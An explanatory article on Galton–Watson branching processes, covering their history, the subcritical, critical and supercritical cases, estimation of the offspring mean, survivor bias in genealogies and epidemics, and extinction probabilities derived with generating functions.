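# Galton–Watson branching processes: extinction and growth when the mean number of offspring is below, at or above one

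## What a branching process is and what question it answers

A Galton–Watson branching process is the simplest mathematical model of a population in which each member produces a random number of new members and then drops out of the count. The members can be men who hand down a surname, neutrons that release other neutrons, people who infect other people, or copies of a mutant gene. Scientists use the model mainly to find out whether a population that starts with one member will die out, and how it grows if it does not.

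An *individual* is the unit the model counts. A *founder* is an individual present at the beginning, and a *line* is a founder and all its descendants. Individuals the same number of steps from the founder form a *generation*. The *offspring distribution* lists the probabilities p0, p1, p2, ... that an individual has 0, 1, 2, ... offspring. Its average is the *mean offspring number*, written m. Most of the theory depends on whether m is below, at or above one.

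### Galton's surnames

The model is named after Francis Galton, the Victorian polymath and eugenicist, and Henry William Watson, a clergyman and mathematician. Galton started from the observation that well-known families tend to die out, whether they are families of aristocrats, men of genius or ordinary townsmen. A common explanation was that comfort and intellect lower fertility. Galton called that conclusion hasty in his preface to Watson and Galton's *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families* (1874). The botanist Alphonse de Candolle had pointed out in 1873 that surnames must disappear by chance alone, since some couples have only daughters and others have no children. Galton argued that nobody could tell whether the recorded losses were a sign of low fertility until somebody worked out how many names would disappear by chance.

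Galton had tried the calculation himself some years earlier. He started with 10,000 people, made simple assumptions about fertility, rounded to the nearest whole number and gave up after a few steps because the labour was "intolerably tedious". He then asked some mathematicians privately, without success, and in 1873 he posed the problem in the *Educational Times*. The first answer he received was, by his account, totally wrong. Watson then took up the problem at Galton's request.

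The problem, which Watson and Galton reprinted in their paper, concerns N adult men with different surnames who colonise a district. In every generation, fixed percentages of the men have zero, one, two, and so on up to five sons who reach adulthood. Galton wanted to know what proportion of the surnames would be extinct after r generations, and how many surnames would have any given number of bearers. Modern teachers often ask a simpler question instead. In the lecture notes *Branching processes*, Žitković (2019) has Galton ask how many sons men must have on average for a family name to continue in perpetuity. Galton's own wording includes neither an average nor perpetuity, but the famous result answers the simpler question.

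Watson calculated the chances for each generation from those of the generation before, and he tried this method on invented figures. In the simplest case that Watson and Galton printed, a man has no son, one son or two sons, with a chance of one third each, so the number of men stays level on average. Yet of a million surnames, 333,333 have died out after the first generation, 481,480 after the second and about 677,000 after the fifth (the paper gives 675,280 because of a small arithmetic error). The method was sound, but Watson and Galton wrongly concluded from it that all surnames die out even in a growing population.

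Irénée-Jules Bienaymé, a French inspector general of finances, had given the right answer 29 years before, in a talk on the multiplication and duration of families at the Société Philomatique in Paris on 29 March 1845. The talk survives as a short report, *De la loi de multiplication et de la durée des familles*, which states without proof what happens when the mean number of sons is below one, equal to one and above one. The statistician Eugene Seneta, in *Bienaymé, Irenée-Jules*, judges the statement completely correct and Galton and Watson's only partly so. Bienaymé intended to publish a fuller memoir, but he wrote in an 1846 letter that his daily work and poor health kept him from preparing his writings properly for print. A proof appeared in 1847 in a treatise by the mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, and Jagers (2009), in *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes,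 from my Perspective*, thinks it plausible that Cournot was reproducing Bienaymé's argument. Galton and Watson seem not to have known of either man's work. Some authors, including Bhattacharya and Waymire (2021) in *Bienaymé–Galton–Watson Simple Branching Process and Extinction*, now credit Bienaymé alongside Galton and Watson.

### The process, step by step

Write Z(n) for the number of individuals in generation n, and start with one founder, so that Z(0) = 1. The founder has a random number of offspring, with chances that the offspring distribution fixes, and leaves the count. Each of its offspring then does the same. As a formula:

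Z(n+1) = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_Z(n)

Here X₁ is the number of offspring of the first individual in generation n, X₂ is the number for the second, and so on. The size of the next generation, Z(n+1), is therefore the sum of Z(n) independent draws from the same offspring distribution. Extinction is permanent because if Z(n) is zero, the sum has no terms, so Z(n+1) and the sizes of all later generations are also zero.

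Žitković describes the process with dice. Each individual throws its own die, which shows 0, 1, 2 and so on with probabilities p0, p1, p2 and so on, and the total thrown is the number of dice in the next round. Unlike a coin-tossing game, which uses the same coin each time, a branching process has a number of dice that depends on earlier throws, which is why a good or bad start has such lasting effects.

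The running example, for this and later calculations, is an individual that has no offspring with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/4 and two with probability 1/2. Žitković uses these numbers in an exercise about bacteria: in one unit of time a bacterium dies, stays as it is or splits in two. A bacterium that stays as it is counts as having one offspring. The mean is

m = 0 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/2 = 1.25,

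so a hundred such bacteria leave 125 on average. One possible line from a single bacterium runs as follows.

| Generation n | Size Z(n) | Offspring of each individual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0 | none left |

The founder splits. One of its two offspring stays as it is and the other splits, which makes three bacteria. Two of those die and the third splits, leaving two, and then both die, which ends the line. The chance that two bacteria both die in the same step is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16. The probability of this exact sequence is the product of the probabilities of its eight draws, three of them 1/2 and five of them 1/4, which comes to 1 in 8,192.

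The eight individuals in this line had seven offspring between them, an average of less than one, although m is 1.25. The average is below one in every line that dies out, because everyone except the founder is somebody's offspring. The mean m is the average over a very large number of draws, and a short line contains few.

How the population reached three bacteria at generation 2 makes no difference to what happens next. Each of the three starts its own line under the same probabilities as the founder. *Branching Processes* (2007), an online notebook on the subject, highlights this property, and most of the calculations in the theory depend on it.

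The draws can come from any physical mechanism, as long as we can say what an individual is and which individuals are its offspring. In *Probability of early infection extinction depends linearly on the virus clearance rate* (2024), the individuals are infected cells, and a cell's offspring are the cells infected by virus particles made in it.

### Four assumptions

The formula is short because it assumes a great deal:

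1. Individuals reproduce independently of one another.
2. All individuals share one offspring distribution.
3. That distribution never changes from one generation to the next.
4. Nothing limits the size of the population.

Most of the mathematics relies on the assumption that individuals reproduce independently. Theodore Harris, who wrote a standard monograph on the theory in 1963, required that the objects in a branching process "must not interfere with one another". He thought this assumption was justified for some populations of physical particles, such as neutrons or cosmic rays, but for biological populations only in very restricted circumstances. Jagers, who has spent much of his career applying branching processes to biology, accepts independence as an idealisation but adds that it obviously takes the theory far from reality. In the case of surnames, for example, brothers who have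 to divide one inheritance might not marry and have children independently of each other.

When individuals share an offspring distribution, they all face the same chances, though their actual numbers of offspring can differ. In real families, the chances themselves may differ. *The Branching Process* (Xia, 2025), a review for ecologists and evolutionary biologists, gives the example of successful mothers who tend to have successful daughters. Some lines are then less likely to die out than others from the outset, and a model with a single offspring distribution leaves out this difference.

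Watson and Bienaymé took different views on whether the offspring probabilities could be treated as constant over time. Watson and Galton conceded that the probabilities would shift as a nation "progressed or retrograded", but thought the change too slow to spoil general conclusions. Bienaymé estimated that recorded history spanned around 200 generations. Families had lasted through it, which suggested a mean above one, yet he doubted that the earth was much more populated than it had once been. He concluded that the mean must sometimes have been above one and sometimes below. Watson's argument may hold over ten generations, but it is hard to defend over two hundred, because a steady surplus of just two per cent per generation would multiply a population more than fiftyfold.

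The model sets no upper limit on numbers, which is harmless while a line is small but makes the model less reliable later in the line's life. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* (2018) treats a mutant gene in a population of constant total size. Carriers of the mutation reproduce independently only while they are a small part of the population. Once they are a large part, more offspring for one carrier leaves less room for the offspring of others, so the assumptions of independence and unlimited growth both fail.

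Watson further simplified the model by ignoring the overlap of generations and treating a man's sons as if they were all born at the same time and died at the same time. This is tolerable when counting in generations instead of years, but a generation then no longer corresponds to a date. The model also leaves out people who take a new surname or change an old one, and for that reason *Introduction to Galton-Watson branching processes*, a set of course notes, rates it as of limited use for explaining actual surnames.

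### Below one, at one and above one

A process is *subcritical* if m is less than one, *critical* if m is exactly one and *supercritical* if m is greater than one. In all three cases, the average size of a generation is multiplied by m at each step.

In a subcritical process, every line dies out with probability one, though it may by chance grow for a while first. Xia illustrates this with invented figures for an invasive hornet. Of 100 queens, 50 leave no daughter queen that reproduces, 30 leave one and 20 leave two. The mean is 0.7, so the invasion is certain to fail.

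In a critical process, the average size of a generation stays the same, but every line still dies out, although this takes longer than in a subcritical process. The one exception is when every individual has exactly one offspring, so the line goes on indefinitely. Bienaymé's example was a population in which each man has either two sons or none, with equal chances. He calculated that about five of a hundred families would be left after eleven or twelve centuries, at three generations to the century. (The English translation of his report has "5th generation", which must be a slip for the 35th, since about 22 families would remain after five generations.)

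A line can last for ever only in a supercritical process, and even there it may die out if an individual has some chance of leaving no offspring, however large m is. Watson's more realistic example is supercritical. He assumed that a man could have up to five sons, with probabilities that Watson and Galton gave as 0.237 for none, 0.396 for one, 0.264 for two and smaller values for the rest. The mean is 1.25, the same as in the running example. By Watson's figures, 533 of every thousand surnames disappear within ten generations. Over that time the number of men grows, on average, more than ninefold.

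The threshold at one is also why the model comes up in discussions of *recursive self-improvement*, in which developers use AI to make better AI, then use that AI to do the same, with or without human researchers involved. If each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement, the process looks supercritical and might sustain itself; if it leads to fewer than one, the process should die out. The comparison depends on being able to count improvements as separate individuals with offspring of their own, and not all published models of AI progress define their threshold that way.

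## Choosing the individual, the generation and the offspring distribution

The mean number of offspring, m, depends on what the modeller counts as an individual and as its offspring. Two people who define either differently can study the same population and get means on opposite sides of one.

### What to count

For surnames, the individual is a man and his offspring are his sons, because daughters traditionally do not pass on the name. The lecture notes *Branching Process* (2021) treat the British royal family this way. Suppose couples have an average of 1.8 children who reach adulthood, and half of these are sons. Then m is 0.9, and every surname will eventually disappear. Counting daughters as well would give 1.8 and wrongly suggest that the names will spread.

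Parents and offspring must also be counted at the same stage of life. Suppose each grown man fathers two sons and half of all boys die young. The mean number of grown sons per grown man is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The mean number of newborn sons per newborn boy is also 1, because half the newborns never become fathers. Counting newborn sons per grown man gives 2, which is wrong because half of those sons will never become grown men.

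The same mistake is easy to make with neutrons. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases about 2.5 new neutrons on average, according to *Neutrons*, an introduction to the physics of fission chains (Noonan, 2014). The average number of new neutrons per neutron, rather than per fission, is smaller because many neutrons escape from the material without splitting anything. If a neutron causes a fission with probability p, then m is about 2.5p, which physicists call the multiplication factor. It reaches one when p is 0.4. At p = 0.3 the chain is subcritical, even though each fission still releases about 2.5 neutrons on average. Noonan points out that using a single p is a simplification, since a neutron born near the surface escapes more easily than one born at the centre.

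For infections, the individual is an infected person, the offspring are the people they infect, and m is what epidemiologists call the basic reproduction number, R0. The difficulty is deciding which places to include. Wang and Valdano (2026), in *Redefining and estimating the early-phase reproduction ratio for epidemic outbreaks*, describe two communities linked by travel. On average, an infected resident of the first infects 0.1 people in that community, and an infected resident of the second infects two people in theirs. Suppose the resident of the first community also infects one person in the second. The first community's reproduction number is then 0.1 if the modeller counts only infections within it and 1.1 if infections anywhere count, and the reproduction number for the whole system is 2. Wang and Valdano show that none of these three numbers reliably indicates how likely an outbreak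 starting in a given place is to take off. They propose a fourth number, which gives more weight to infections in places where the disease is likely to keep spreading. For the first months of COVID-19 in Canada, this number was above 2 in Québec and close to 1 in each of seven other provinces.

The length of a generation is also a choice. In the running example, a generation is one unit of time and m is 1.25. If a generation instead lasts until the bacterium either dies or splits, the probabilities of dying and splitting become 1/3 and 2/3, and m is 4/3. If a generation is two units of time, m is 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. All three values are above one, because a consistent change of generation alters the size of m but does not move it across one. To work out from m how fast the population grows or shrinks, we also need to know how long a generation takes.

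### Three standard offspring distributions

A modeller rarely has enough data to estimate p0, p1, p2 and so on separately, so they usually pick a formula that determines them all from a single number. The formulas differ in their *offspring variance*, σ², which is the average squared difference between an individual's number of offspring and m. In the running example, σ² is 0.6875.

The simplest offspring distribution is the all-or-two distribution, which Balister (2006) calls "split or die". An individual has two offspring with probability p and none with probability 1 − p, so the mean is 2p and the variance is 4p(1 − p). It describes cells that either divide or die, and Bienaymé's hypothetical men who have either two sons or none.

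The *Poisson distribution* gives k offspring with probability

p_k = e^(−m) m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! = 1). Its mean and its variance are both m. As Müller and Hösel (2023), in *Contact tracing & super-spreaders in the branching-process model*, explain, it arises when everyone is infectious for the same fixed period and passes on the infection at the same constant rate.

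If the infectious period varies in a particular way, the result is the *geometric distribution*:

p_k = (1 − r) r^k

The geometric distribution has mean m = r/(1 − r) and variance m(1 + m). It arises when an infected person is equally likely to recover at any moment, however long the illness has already lasted. The next event is then either a new infection, with probability r, or recovery, with probability 1 − r, regardless of what happened before. The number of offspring is the number of infections before recovery. Some books start the geometric distribution at one instead of zero, as *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community* (2020) does in a list of standard distributions. With that version every individual has offspring and no line can die out, so it is worth checking which one a piece of software uses.

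With the mean set to 1.25 throughout, the distributions look like this:

| Distribution | No offspring | One | Two | Three or more | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| All-or-two | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Poisson | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.25 |
| Geometric | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 2.81 |

Real infections can be more uneven than any of these. *A dynamic power-law sexual network model of gonorrhoea outbreaks* estimates that the number of people one person infects has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 6.8. A geometric distribution with that mean would have a variance of 2.64. Epidemiologists model such cases with the *negative binomial distribution*, which has a second parameter, k, and a variance of m(1 + m/k). It is the geometric distribution when k is 1 and approaches the Poisson as k grows. For gonorrhoea the estimate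 of k was 0.257, which implies that about 64% of infected people infect nobody, compared with 30% under a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

An offspring distribution can fit the data well without identifying the mechanism behind them. In *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea*, the negative binomial comes from lasting differences in infectiousness between people. Müller and Hösel get similarly wide variation in offspring numbers from a population of identical people, any of whom may happen to visit a crowded restaurant while infectious. Wang and Valdano suspect that the extra variance is often a proxy for clustering in places, households and classrooms.

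### Estimating m from a record of generations

With a record of the generation sizes, the estimate of m is a single division:

estimated m = all offspring ÷ all parents = (Z(1) + … + Z(n)) / (Z(0) + … + Z(n−1))

Here "parents" includes individuals who had the chance to reproduce and left no offspring. This estimate, called the Harris estimator, is the value of m that makes the record most probable, without any assumption about the shape of the offspring distribution. According to *On qualitative robustness of the Lotka–Nagaev estimator for the offspring mean* (2014), this remains true when the observer knows the whole family tree. Knowing who descended from whom doesn't change the estimate, because it depends only on the totals. The Lotka–Nagaev estimator is simpler. It divides the size of the latest generation by the size of the one before, and it may be the only option when nobody watched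 the population for long.

Take an invented record of a population with four founders:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The parents are generations 0 to 3, a total of 4 + 3 + 5 + 8 = 20 individuals. Their offspring are generations 1 to 4, a total of 3 + 5 + 8 + 9 = 25. The estimate is therefore 25/20 = 1.25. The nine individuals in generation 4 are not counted as parents because nobody has yet seen how many offspring they will have. Including them would give 25/29, or about 0.86, and make a growing population look like a shrinking one. The Lotka–Nagaev estimate is 9/8, or about 1.13.

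Twenty parents are too few to show that the population is supercritical. The total number of offspring of a given number of parents has a variance of σ² times that number, so the estimate has a standard error of about

√(σ² / number of parents)

If σ² is 0.6875, as in the running example, the standard error is 0.19. The usual interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate is 0.88 to 1.62, which includes one. If the offspring distribution is geometric, the interval is 0.50 to 2.00. With so few parents, these intervals are only a rough guide, and in practice the observer also has to estimate σ².

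An observer needs about 44 parents with the variance of the running example, or 180 with the geometric distribution, to narrow the margin to 0.25 either way, which is just enough to distinguish an estimate of 1.25 from one. For the gonorrhoea figures, a margin of 0.2 requires about 680 parents. *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community* shows that the estimate converges to the true m in supercritical lines that survive, because the growing population supplies more parents. If a line dies out, it supplies no more parents, and the estimate still depends on the chance outcomes of a few individuals.

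### Records that include only the survivors

The standard error is valid only if the record is a fair sample. Often the record contains only lines that lasted long enough for someone to notice, which makes the estimate of m too high.

In the running example, the true mean is 1.25 in every generation. Suppose a researcher follows a very large number of lines, each from one founder, for five generations and then discards those that have died out, about 45% of them. In the remaining lines, the founders average 1.74 offspring, and parents in the next four generations average 1.45, 1.34, 1.29 and 1.27. Dividing all offspring by all parents gives 1.35 for these lines, but 1.25 if the extinct lines are included. A founder with two offspring has two chances of leaving descendants, so such founders are over-represented among the surviving lines. The bias fades in later generations because the survival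 of a line with many members depends much less on any one of them.

When a record of founders and their descendants contains this error, every founder has offspring and the ratio of offspring to parents falls from one generation to the next. The falling ratio alone is weak evidence of the error, since a real decline in fertility or transmission would look the same.

*State Views and Local Views of Population* (2024), which compares Chinese lineage genealogies with household registers in Liaoning, notes that the genealogies usually omit sons who died without male offspring. The demographer Zhongwei Zhao simulated the effect of these omissions on a computer. For the first four or five generations, men in surviving male lines had more children on average than men in all lines, according to the summary of his results in *Analysing Biases in Genealogies Using Demographic Microsimulation* (Calderón-Bernal,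 Alburez-Gutierrez and Zagheni, 2025).

Family trees can overstate or understate fertility, depending on which relatives they leave out. Calderón-Bernal and colleagues simulated Sweden's population from 1751 to 2022 and reconstructed the family trees of a sample of the people alive at the end. Trees that included all the children of every direct ancestor overstated the number of children per woman by 6% before 1900 and by 21% over the whole period. The bias was larger in recent times, the reverse of the pattern among founders, though the trees covered those years only partly. Trees that listed only direct ancestors understated fertility by 42%, because most of the ancestors' brothers and sisters were missing.

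Epidemiologists face the same selection, because they rarely study outbreaks that died out early. Ali, Overton and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic epidemic models overestimate the basic reproduction number of observed outbreaks*, show that fitting a model without chance to the early growth of a major outbreak overestimates R0, because the model cannot account for early growth that was fast by luck. They correct for this by fitting a model of how outbreaks grow *given* that they become major. Wang and Valdano found the same overestimate in simulated epidemics when they used data from only a small outbreak, and it shrank as the outbreak grew.

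### One offspring under two parents

In a branching process every individual except a founder has exactly one parent, but records often show more than one. A child has a mother and a father, and *Estimation in emerging epidemics* notes that contact tracers may find several people who could have infected the same patient. If five of the 25 offspring in the invented record are each listed under two parents, adding up the parents' lists gives 30 offspring and raises the estimated mean from 1.25 to 1.5.

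The observer can check for double counting by comparing that sum with the number of distinct individuals in the later generations. The sum is 30, but there are only 25 individuals. To correct the estimate, the observer can assign each shared offspring to one parent or credit half of it to each of two parents. Both methods give a total of 25 and a mean of 1.25, but the choice affects the estimate of the variance.

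When an infected person meets somebody who already has the disease, no new case occurs, but a branching process model of the epidemic adds one anyway. *Stochastic epidemics in a heterogeneous community* (2020) calls these extra individuals "ghosts". They are rare while few people have been infected, and the branching process matches the epidemic exactly until the first one appears.

Duplicate *parents* have the opposite effect. In the Swedish simulations, a woman could appear in two family trees, each time as the mother of a different child. If the trees were merged without removing the copies, she was counted as two mothers with one child each. With these duplicates left in, the trees of direct ancestors understated fertility by 66% instead of 42%.

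## Calculating generation sizes and the chance of extinction

An offspring distribution describes one step, from parents to their offspring. To find the likely size of the tenth generation, or the chance that a line has ended by then, we have to combine ten steps, and there are far too many possible family trees to list. In the running example, nobody has more than two offspring, yet the tenth generation can have up to 1,024 members. Watson avoided listing the trees by writing the whole offspring distribution as a single function and substituting that function into itself once per generation. Bacaër (2011), in *A Short History of Mathematical Population Dynamics*, writes that this method was well known in Watson's day and credits it to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre.

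### The generating function

The *generating function* of an offspring distribution is

f(s) = p0 + p1 s + p2 s² + p3 s³ + …

where s is a number between 0 and 1. The powers of s keep the probabilities apart, so that the coefficient of s^k is the chance of having k offspring. For the running example,

f(s) = 1/4 + s/4 + s²/2

The value of f(s) can also be read as a probability. Suppose each offspring has some property with probability s, independently of the others. The chance that all k offspring of an individual have the property is s^k, and f(s) is the average of s^k over the possible values of k. So f(s) is the chance that all of an individual's offspring have the property, which includes the case of no offspring. If each new bacterium in the running example carries a certain mutation with probability 0.9, the chance that all of a parent's offspring carry it is f(0.9) = 0.25 + 0.225 +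 0.405 = 0.88, where the 0.25 comes from parents with no offspring. Later, the property will be that the offspring's line dies out.

Setting s = 0 removes every term except the first, so f(0) = p0. Setting s = 1 adds up all the probabilities, so f(1) = 1 for every offspring distribution. The slope of the function is

f′(s) = p1 + 2p2 s + 3p3 s² + …

and at s = 1 this is p1 + 2p2 + 3p3 + …, which is the mean offspring number m. In the running example f′(s) = 1/4 + s, so the slope at 1 is 1.25. The variance comes from the second derivative. Linda Allen, in the survey *Branching Processes*, gives it as σ² = f″(1) + m − m², which in the running example is 1 + 1.25 − 1.5625 = 0.6875.

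### From one generation to the next

We write f_n(s) for the generating function of Z(n), the size of generation n. The coefficient of s^k in f_n(s) is the chance that generation n has exactly k members. We can build f_n from f in three steps.

Two individuals have three offspring between them if they have none and three, one and two, two and one, or three and none, so the chance of this is p0p3 + p1p2 + p2p1 + p3p0. This is also the coefficient of s³ in f(s)², and the same holds for every other total. The combined offspring of two individuals therefore have the generating function f(s)², and those of k individuals have f(s)^k. This relies on the model's assumptions that individuals reproduce independently and share one offspring distribution.

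Next, allow for the fact that the number of parents is itself random. If generation n has k members, generation n+1 has the generating function f(s)^k. Weighting each case by its probability gives

f_(n+1)(s) = P(Z(n) = 0) + P(Z(n) = 1) f(s) + P(Z(n) = 2) f(s)² + …

The right-hand side is f_n with f(s) written in place of s, so f_(n+1)(s) = f_n(f(s)).

Generation 0 has exactly one member, the founder, so f_0(s) = s. Applying the rule once gives f_1(s) = f(s), and applying it again gives f_2(s) = f(f(s)). In general, the generating function of generation n is f applied n times, called the *n-fold composition* of f.

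For the second generation of the running example, this works out as

f(f(s)) = (11 + 4s + 9s² + 4s³ + 4s⁴) / 32

A line from one bacterium therefore has probability 11/32 of being extinct by generation 2. The probabilities that it has one, two, three or four members in that generation are 4/32, 9/32, 4/32 and 4/32, respectively. Two members are more likely than one because the line can reach two in more ways.

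The composition uses the same f every time because the offspring distribution never changes. If it did change, we would compose each generation's own function in the right order. In one of Žitković's exercises, the functions alternate because odd and even generations follow two different distributions.

Since every layer of the composition is the same function, we can also write the rule as

f_(n+1)(s) = f(f_n(s))

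In this form, the calculation splits the family tree at the founder. Each of the founder's offspring starts its own line, and generation n+1 of the whole tree is generation n of those lines combined.

### The mean and variance of a generation

The mean size of generation n is the slope of f_n at s = 1. By the chain rule, the slope of f(f_n(s)) is f′(f_n(s)) × f_n′(s). At s = 1 the first factor is f′(1) = m, because f_n(1) = 1. Each new generation therefore multiplies the mean by m, and starting from one founder,

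mean of Z(n) = m^n

Bacaër attributes this derivation to the Danish actuary Johan Frederik Steffensen, who published it in 1933. Roch (2014), in *Modern Discrete Probability*, uses a shorter argument without generating functions. If generation n has k members, the next has mk on average, whatever k is. This argument does not require individuals to reproduce independently. Brothers could influence each other's chances of having children, and the mean size of generation n would still be m^n, as long as a man had m sons on average regardless of how many men were in his generation.

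Independence does matter for the variance. The size of generation n+1 varies for two reasons. The k members of generation n have random numbers of offspring, which adds a variance of kσ², or m^n σ² on average. And k is itself random. If generation n is larger than expected by some number, the next generation will on average be larger by m times that number, so the existing variance is multiplied by m². Together,

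variance of Z(n+1) = m^n σ² + m² × variance of Z(n)

Since the founder generation has no variance, repeated use of this rule gives the two formulas in Allen's survey:

variance of Z(n) = σ² m^(n−1) (m^n − 1) / (m − 1) if m is not 1

variance of Z(n) = nσ² if m = 1

An easy way to check a printed version of the first formula is to set n = 1, which must give σ². The formula in Žitković's notes fails this test because it gives the variance of generation n+1 instead of generation n.

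In the running example, generation 5 has a mean of 3.05, a variance of 13.8 and a standard deviation of 3.7. Generation 10 has a mean of 9.3 and a standard deviation of 13. In both generations the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so the mean is a poor forecast for any one line. In Watson's first example, where a man is equally likely to have no sons, one son or two sons, σ² is 2/3. The mean number of men per surname stays at one, while the variance rises by 2/3 every generation.

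### The chance of having died out by generation n

A line is extinct by generation n if Z(n) = 0. The chance of this is the constant term of f_n(s), which we get by setting s to zero. Write q_n for f_n(0). Then q_0 = 0, since the founder is alive at the start, and the composition rule gives

q_(n+1) = f(q_n)

The rule also follows from the meaning of f. A line is extinct by generation n+1 if the lines started by the founder's offspring all die out within n generations. Each of those lines does so with probability q_n, independently of the others, so the chance that all of them do is f(q_n).

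This saves a great deal of work. The full generating function of generation 5 in the running example is a polynomial with powers of s up to 32, but to find the chance of extinction we only have to evaluate a quadratic five times:

q_1 = f(0) = 0.25

q_2 = f(0.25) = 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 = 0.344

and so on. The difference between one value and the next is the chance that the line ends in exactly that generation, as the University of Auckland's *Extinction in Branching Processes*, a chapter of lecture notes, points out.

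| Generation n | Extinct by generation n | First empty generation is n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.344 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.395 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.427 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.448 | 0.021 |

By generation 10 the chance of extinction has risen to 0.489. It keeps rising after that, but never passes 0.5.

### Why the limit is the smallest root

The *extinction probability*, q, is the chance that the line dies out sooner or later. The central theorem is that q is the smallest solution of

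f(s) = s

between 0 and 1. Mathematicians call such a solution a root of the equation, or a fixed point of f, because f leaves it unchanged. The proof needs only the sequence q_0, q_1, q_2 and so on.

The sequence never decreases, because a line that is extinct by generation n is still extinct at generation n+1. Its terms are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1. A sequence that never decreases and is bounded above converges to a limit. Here the limit is q, because any line that dies out does so by some particular generation.

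As n grows, the left side of the rule q_(n+1) = f(q_n) approaches q. The right side approaches f(q) because f is continuous, meaning that a small change in s makes only a small change in f(s). Hence q = f(q), so q is a root.

The limit q is also the smallest root between 0 and 1. Let r be any root in that range. The sequence starts at q_0 = 0, so q_0 ≤ r. Since f never decreases as s increases, q_1 = f(q_0) ≤ f(r) = r. Applying f repeatedly shows the same for every later term, so the limit q is also at most r.

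For the running example, the equation is

1/4 + s/4 + s²/2 = s

Multiplying by 4 and collecting terms gives 2s² − 3s + 1 = 0, or (2s − 1)(s − 1) = 0. The roots are 1/2 and 1, so the extinction probability is 1/2, which agrees with the sequence in the table. Since 1 is always a root, the Auckland notes recommend using it to factorise such equations quickly.

The other root does not have to lie between 0 and 1. In one of the Auckland examples, an individual has two chances to produce an offspring, each with success probability 1/4. The mean number of offspring is 1/2, and the roots are 1 and 9. Since 9 cannot be a probability, the extinction probability is 1.

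### When there is a root below one

Whether f(s) = s has a root below 1 depends on the shape of f. The roots are the values of s between 0 and 1 at which the graph of f meets the diagonal y = s. The graph starts at height p0 at s = 0 and ends at height 1 at s = 1, so it always meets the diagonal at s = 1.

Suppose for now that an individual has some chance of leaving two or more offspring. The second derivative,

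f″(s) = 2p2 + 6p3 s + 12p4 s² + …

is then positive for every s between 0 and 1. The curve gets steeper all the way from left to right, a property that mathematicians call strict convexity. Its steepest point is the right-hand end, where the slope is m.

If m is at most one, the curve is less steep than the diagonal everywhere to the left of s = 1, so the gap f(s) − s shrinks steadily from left to right. Since the gap is zero at s = 1, it must be positive everywhere before that. The only root is therefore 1, and extinction is certain. Lines with a mean of exactly one can last much longer than lines with a mean well below one.

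If m is greater than one, the curve is steeper than the diagonal at s = 1, so it lies below the diagonal just to the left of that point. At s = 0 the curve has height p0, which is at least zero, the height of the diagonal. The curve must therefore meet the diagonal again, either at s = 0 or between 0 and 1, which gives a root below 1. There is only one such root, because a strictly convex curve can meet a straight line at most twice. The extinction probability is therefore less than 1. It is zero only if p0 is zero, which means every individual leaves at least one offspring.

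Roch shows that, in the supercritical case, applying f repeatedly to any number below q produces a sequence that rises to q, while starting strictly between q and 1 produces one that falls to q. A sequence converges to 1 only if it starts there. The extinction calculation starts at zero, so it converges to q rather than 1.

Steffensen found another way to locate the smaller root, which removes the root at 1 before doing anything else. Because the probabilities add up to one, f(s) = s means the same as

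1 − s = p1(1 − s) + p2(1 − s²) + p3(1 − s³) + …

For any s other than 1, we can divide both sides by 1 − s:

1 = p1 + p2(1 + s) + p3(1 + s + s²) + …

As s goes from 0 to 1, the right-hand side rises from 1 − p0 to m. If p0 is positive, it starts below 1, so it equals 1 for some s strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when m is greater than one. In the running example the equation is 1 = 1/4 + (1 + s)/2, so we get s = 1/2 without solving a quadratic.

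### When nobody has more than one offspring

The convexity argument fails if nobody ever has two or more offspring, because the curve is then a straight line. This case is easy to treat separately, and Wu (2015) excludes it in *Galton-Watson tree* by assuming that p0 + p1 is less than 1.

If each individual has one offspring with probability p1 and none with probability p0 > 0, then f(s) = p0 + p1 s. The only root of f(s) = s is 1, so extinction is certain. A line that starts with one individual reaches generation n only if the single member of each earlier generation has an offspring, which happens with probability p1^n.

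If everyone has exactly one offspring, f(s) = s, so every number from 0 to 1 solves the equation s = f(s). The smallest solution, 0, is the correct probability of extinction, since the line never ends. This is the only process with a mean of exactly one in which extinction is not certain.

Žitković points out that the extinction probability, q, jumps here. It is 1 if each individual has a one-in-a-million chance of failing to leave its one successor, and 0 if that chance is zero. Because q measures eventual extinction, the jump may have no visible effect for a long time. With a failure rate of one in a million, the line still has a 99.9% chance of lasting a thousand generations.

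### Formulas for common offspring distributions

With Steffensen's equation, we can solve every case in which nobody has more than two offspring. The equation becomes 1 = p1 + p2(1 + s), so the second root is p0/p2. If p0 is smaller than p2, this root is the extinction probability, and otherwise extinction is certain. The extinction probability therefore depends only on the ratio p0/p2, and p1 has no effect if that ratio stays the same. So we get the same answer whether we count a bacterium that stays as it is as one offspring or wait until it dies or splits. The first method gives (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, and the second gives (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2.

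For the all-or-two distribution, in which an individual has two offspring with probability p and none otherwise, the formula is

q = (1 − p)/p if p is greater than 1/2

and q = 1 if p is 1/2 or less. At p = 0.6, for example, q is 2/3. The expression (1 − p)/p is a root for every positive p, and lies above 1 when p is below 1/2. As p rises, this root moves down, reaches 1 when the mean is one, and only then enters the range of possible probabilities.

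Žitković considers families in which every man has exactly two children, each a son with probability b. The mean number of sons is 2b, and if b is greater than 1/2, the extinction probability is ((1 − b)/b)². With b = 0.51, the mean is 1.02 and 92% of surnames eventually disappear.

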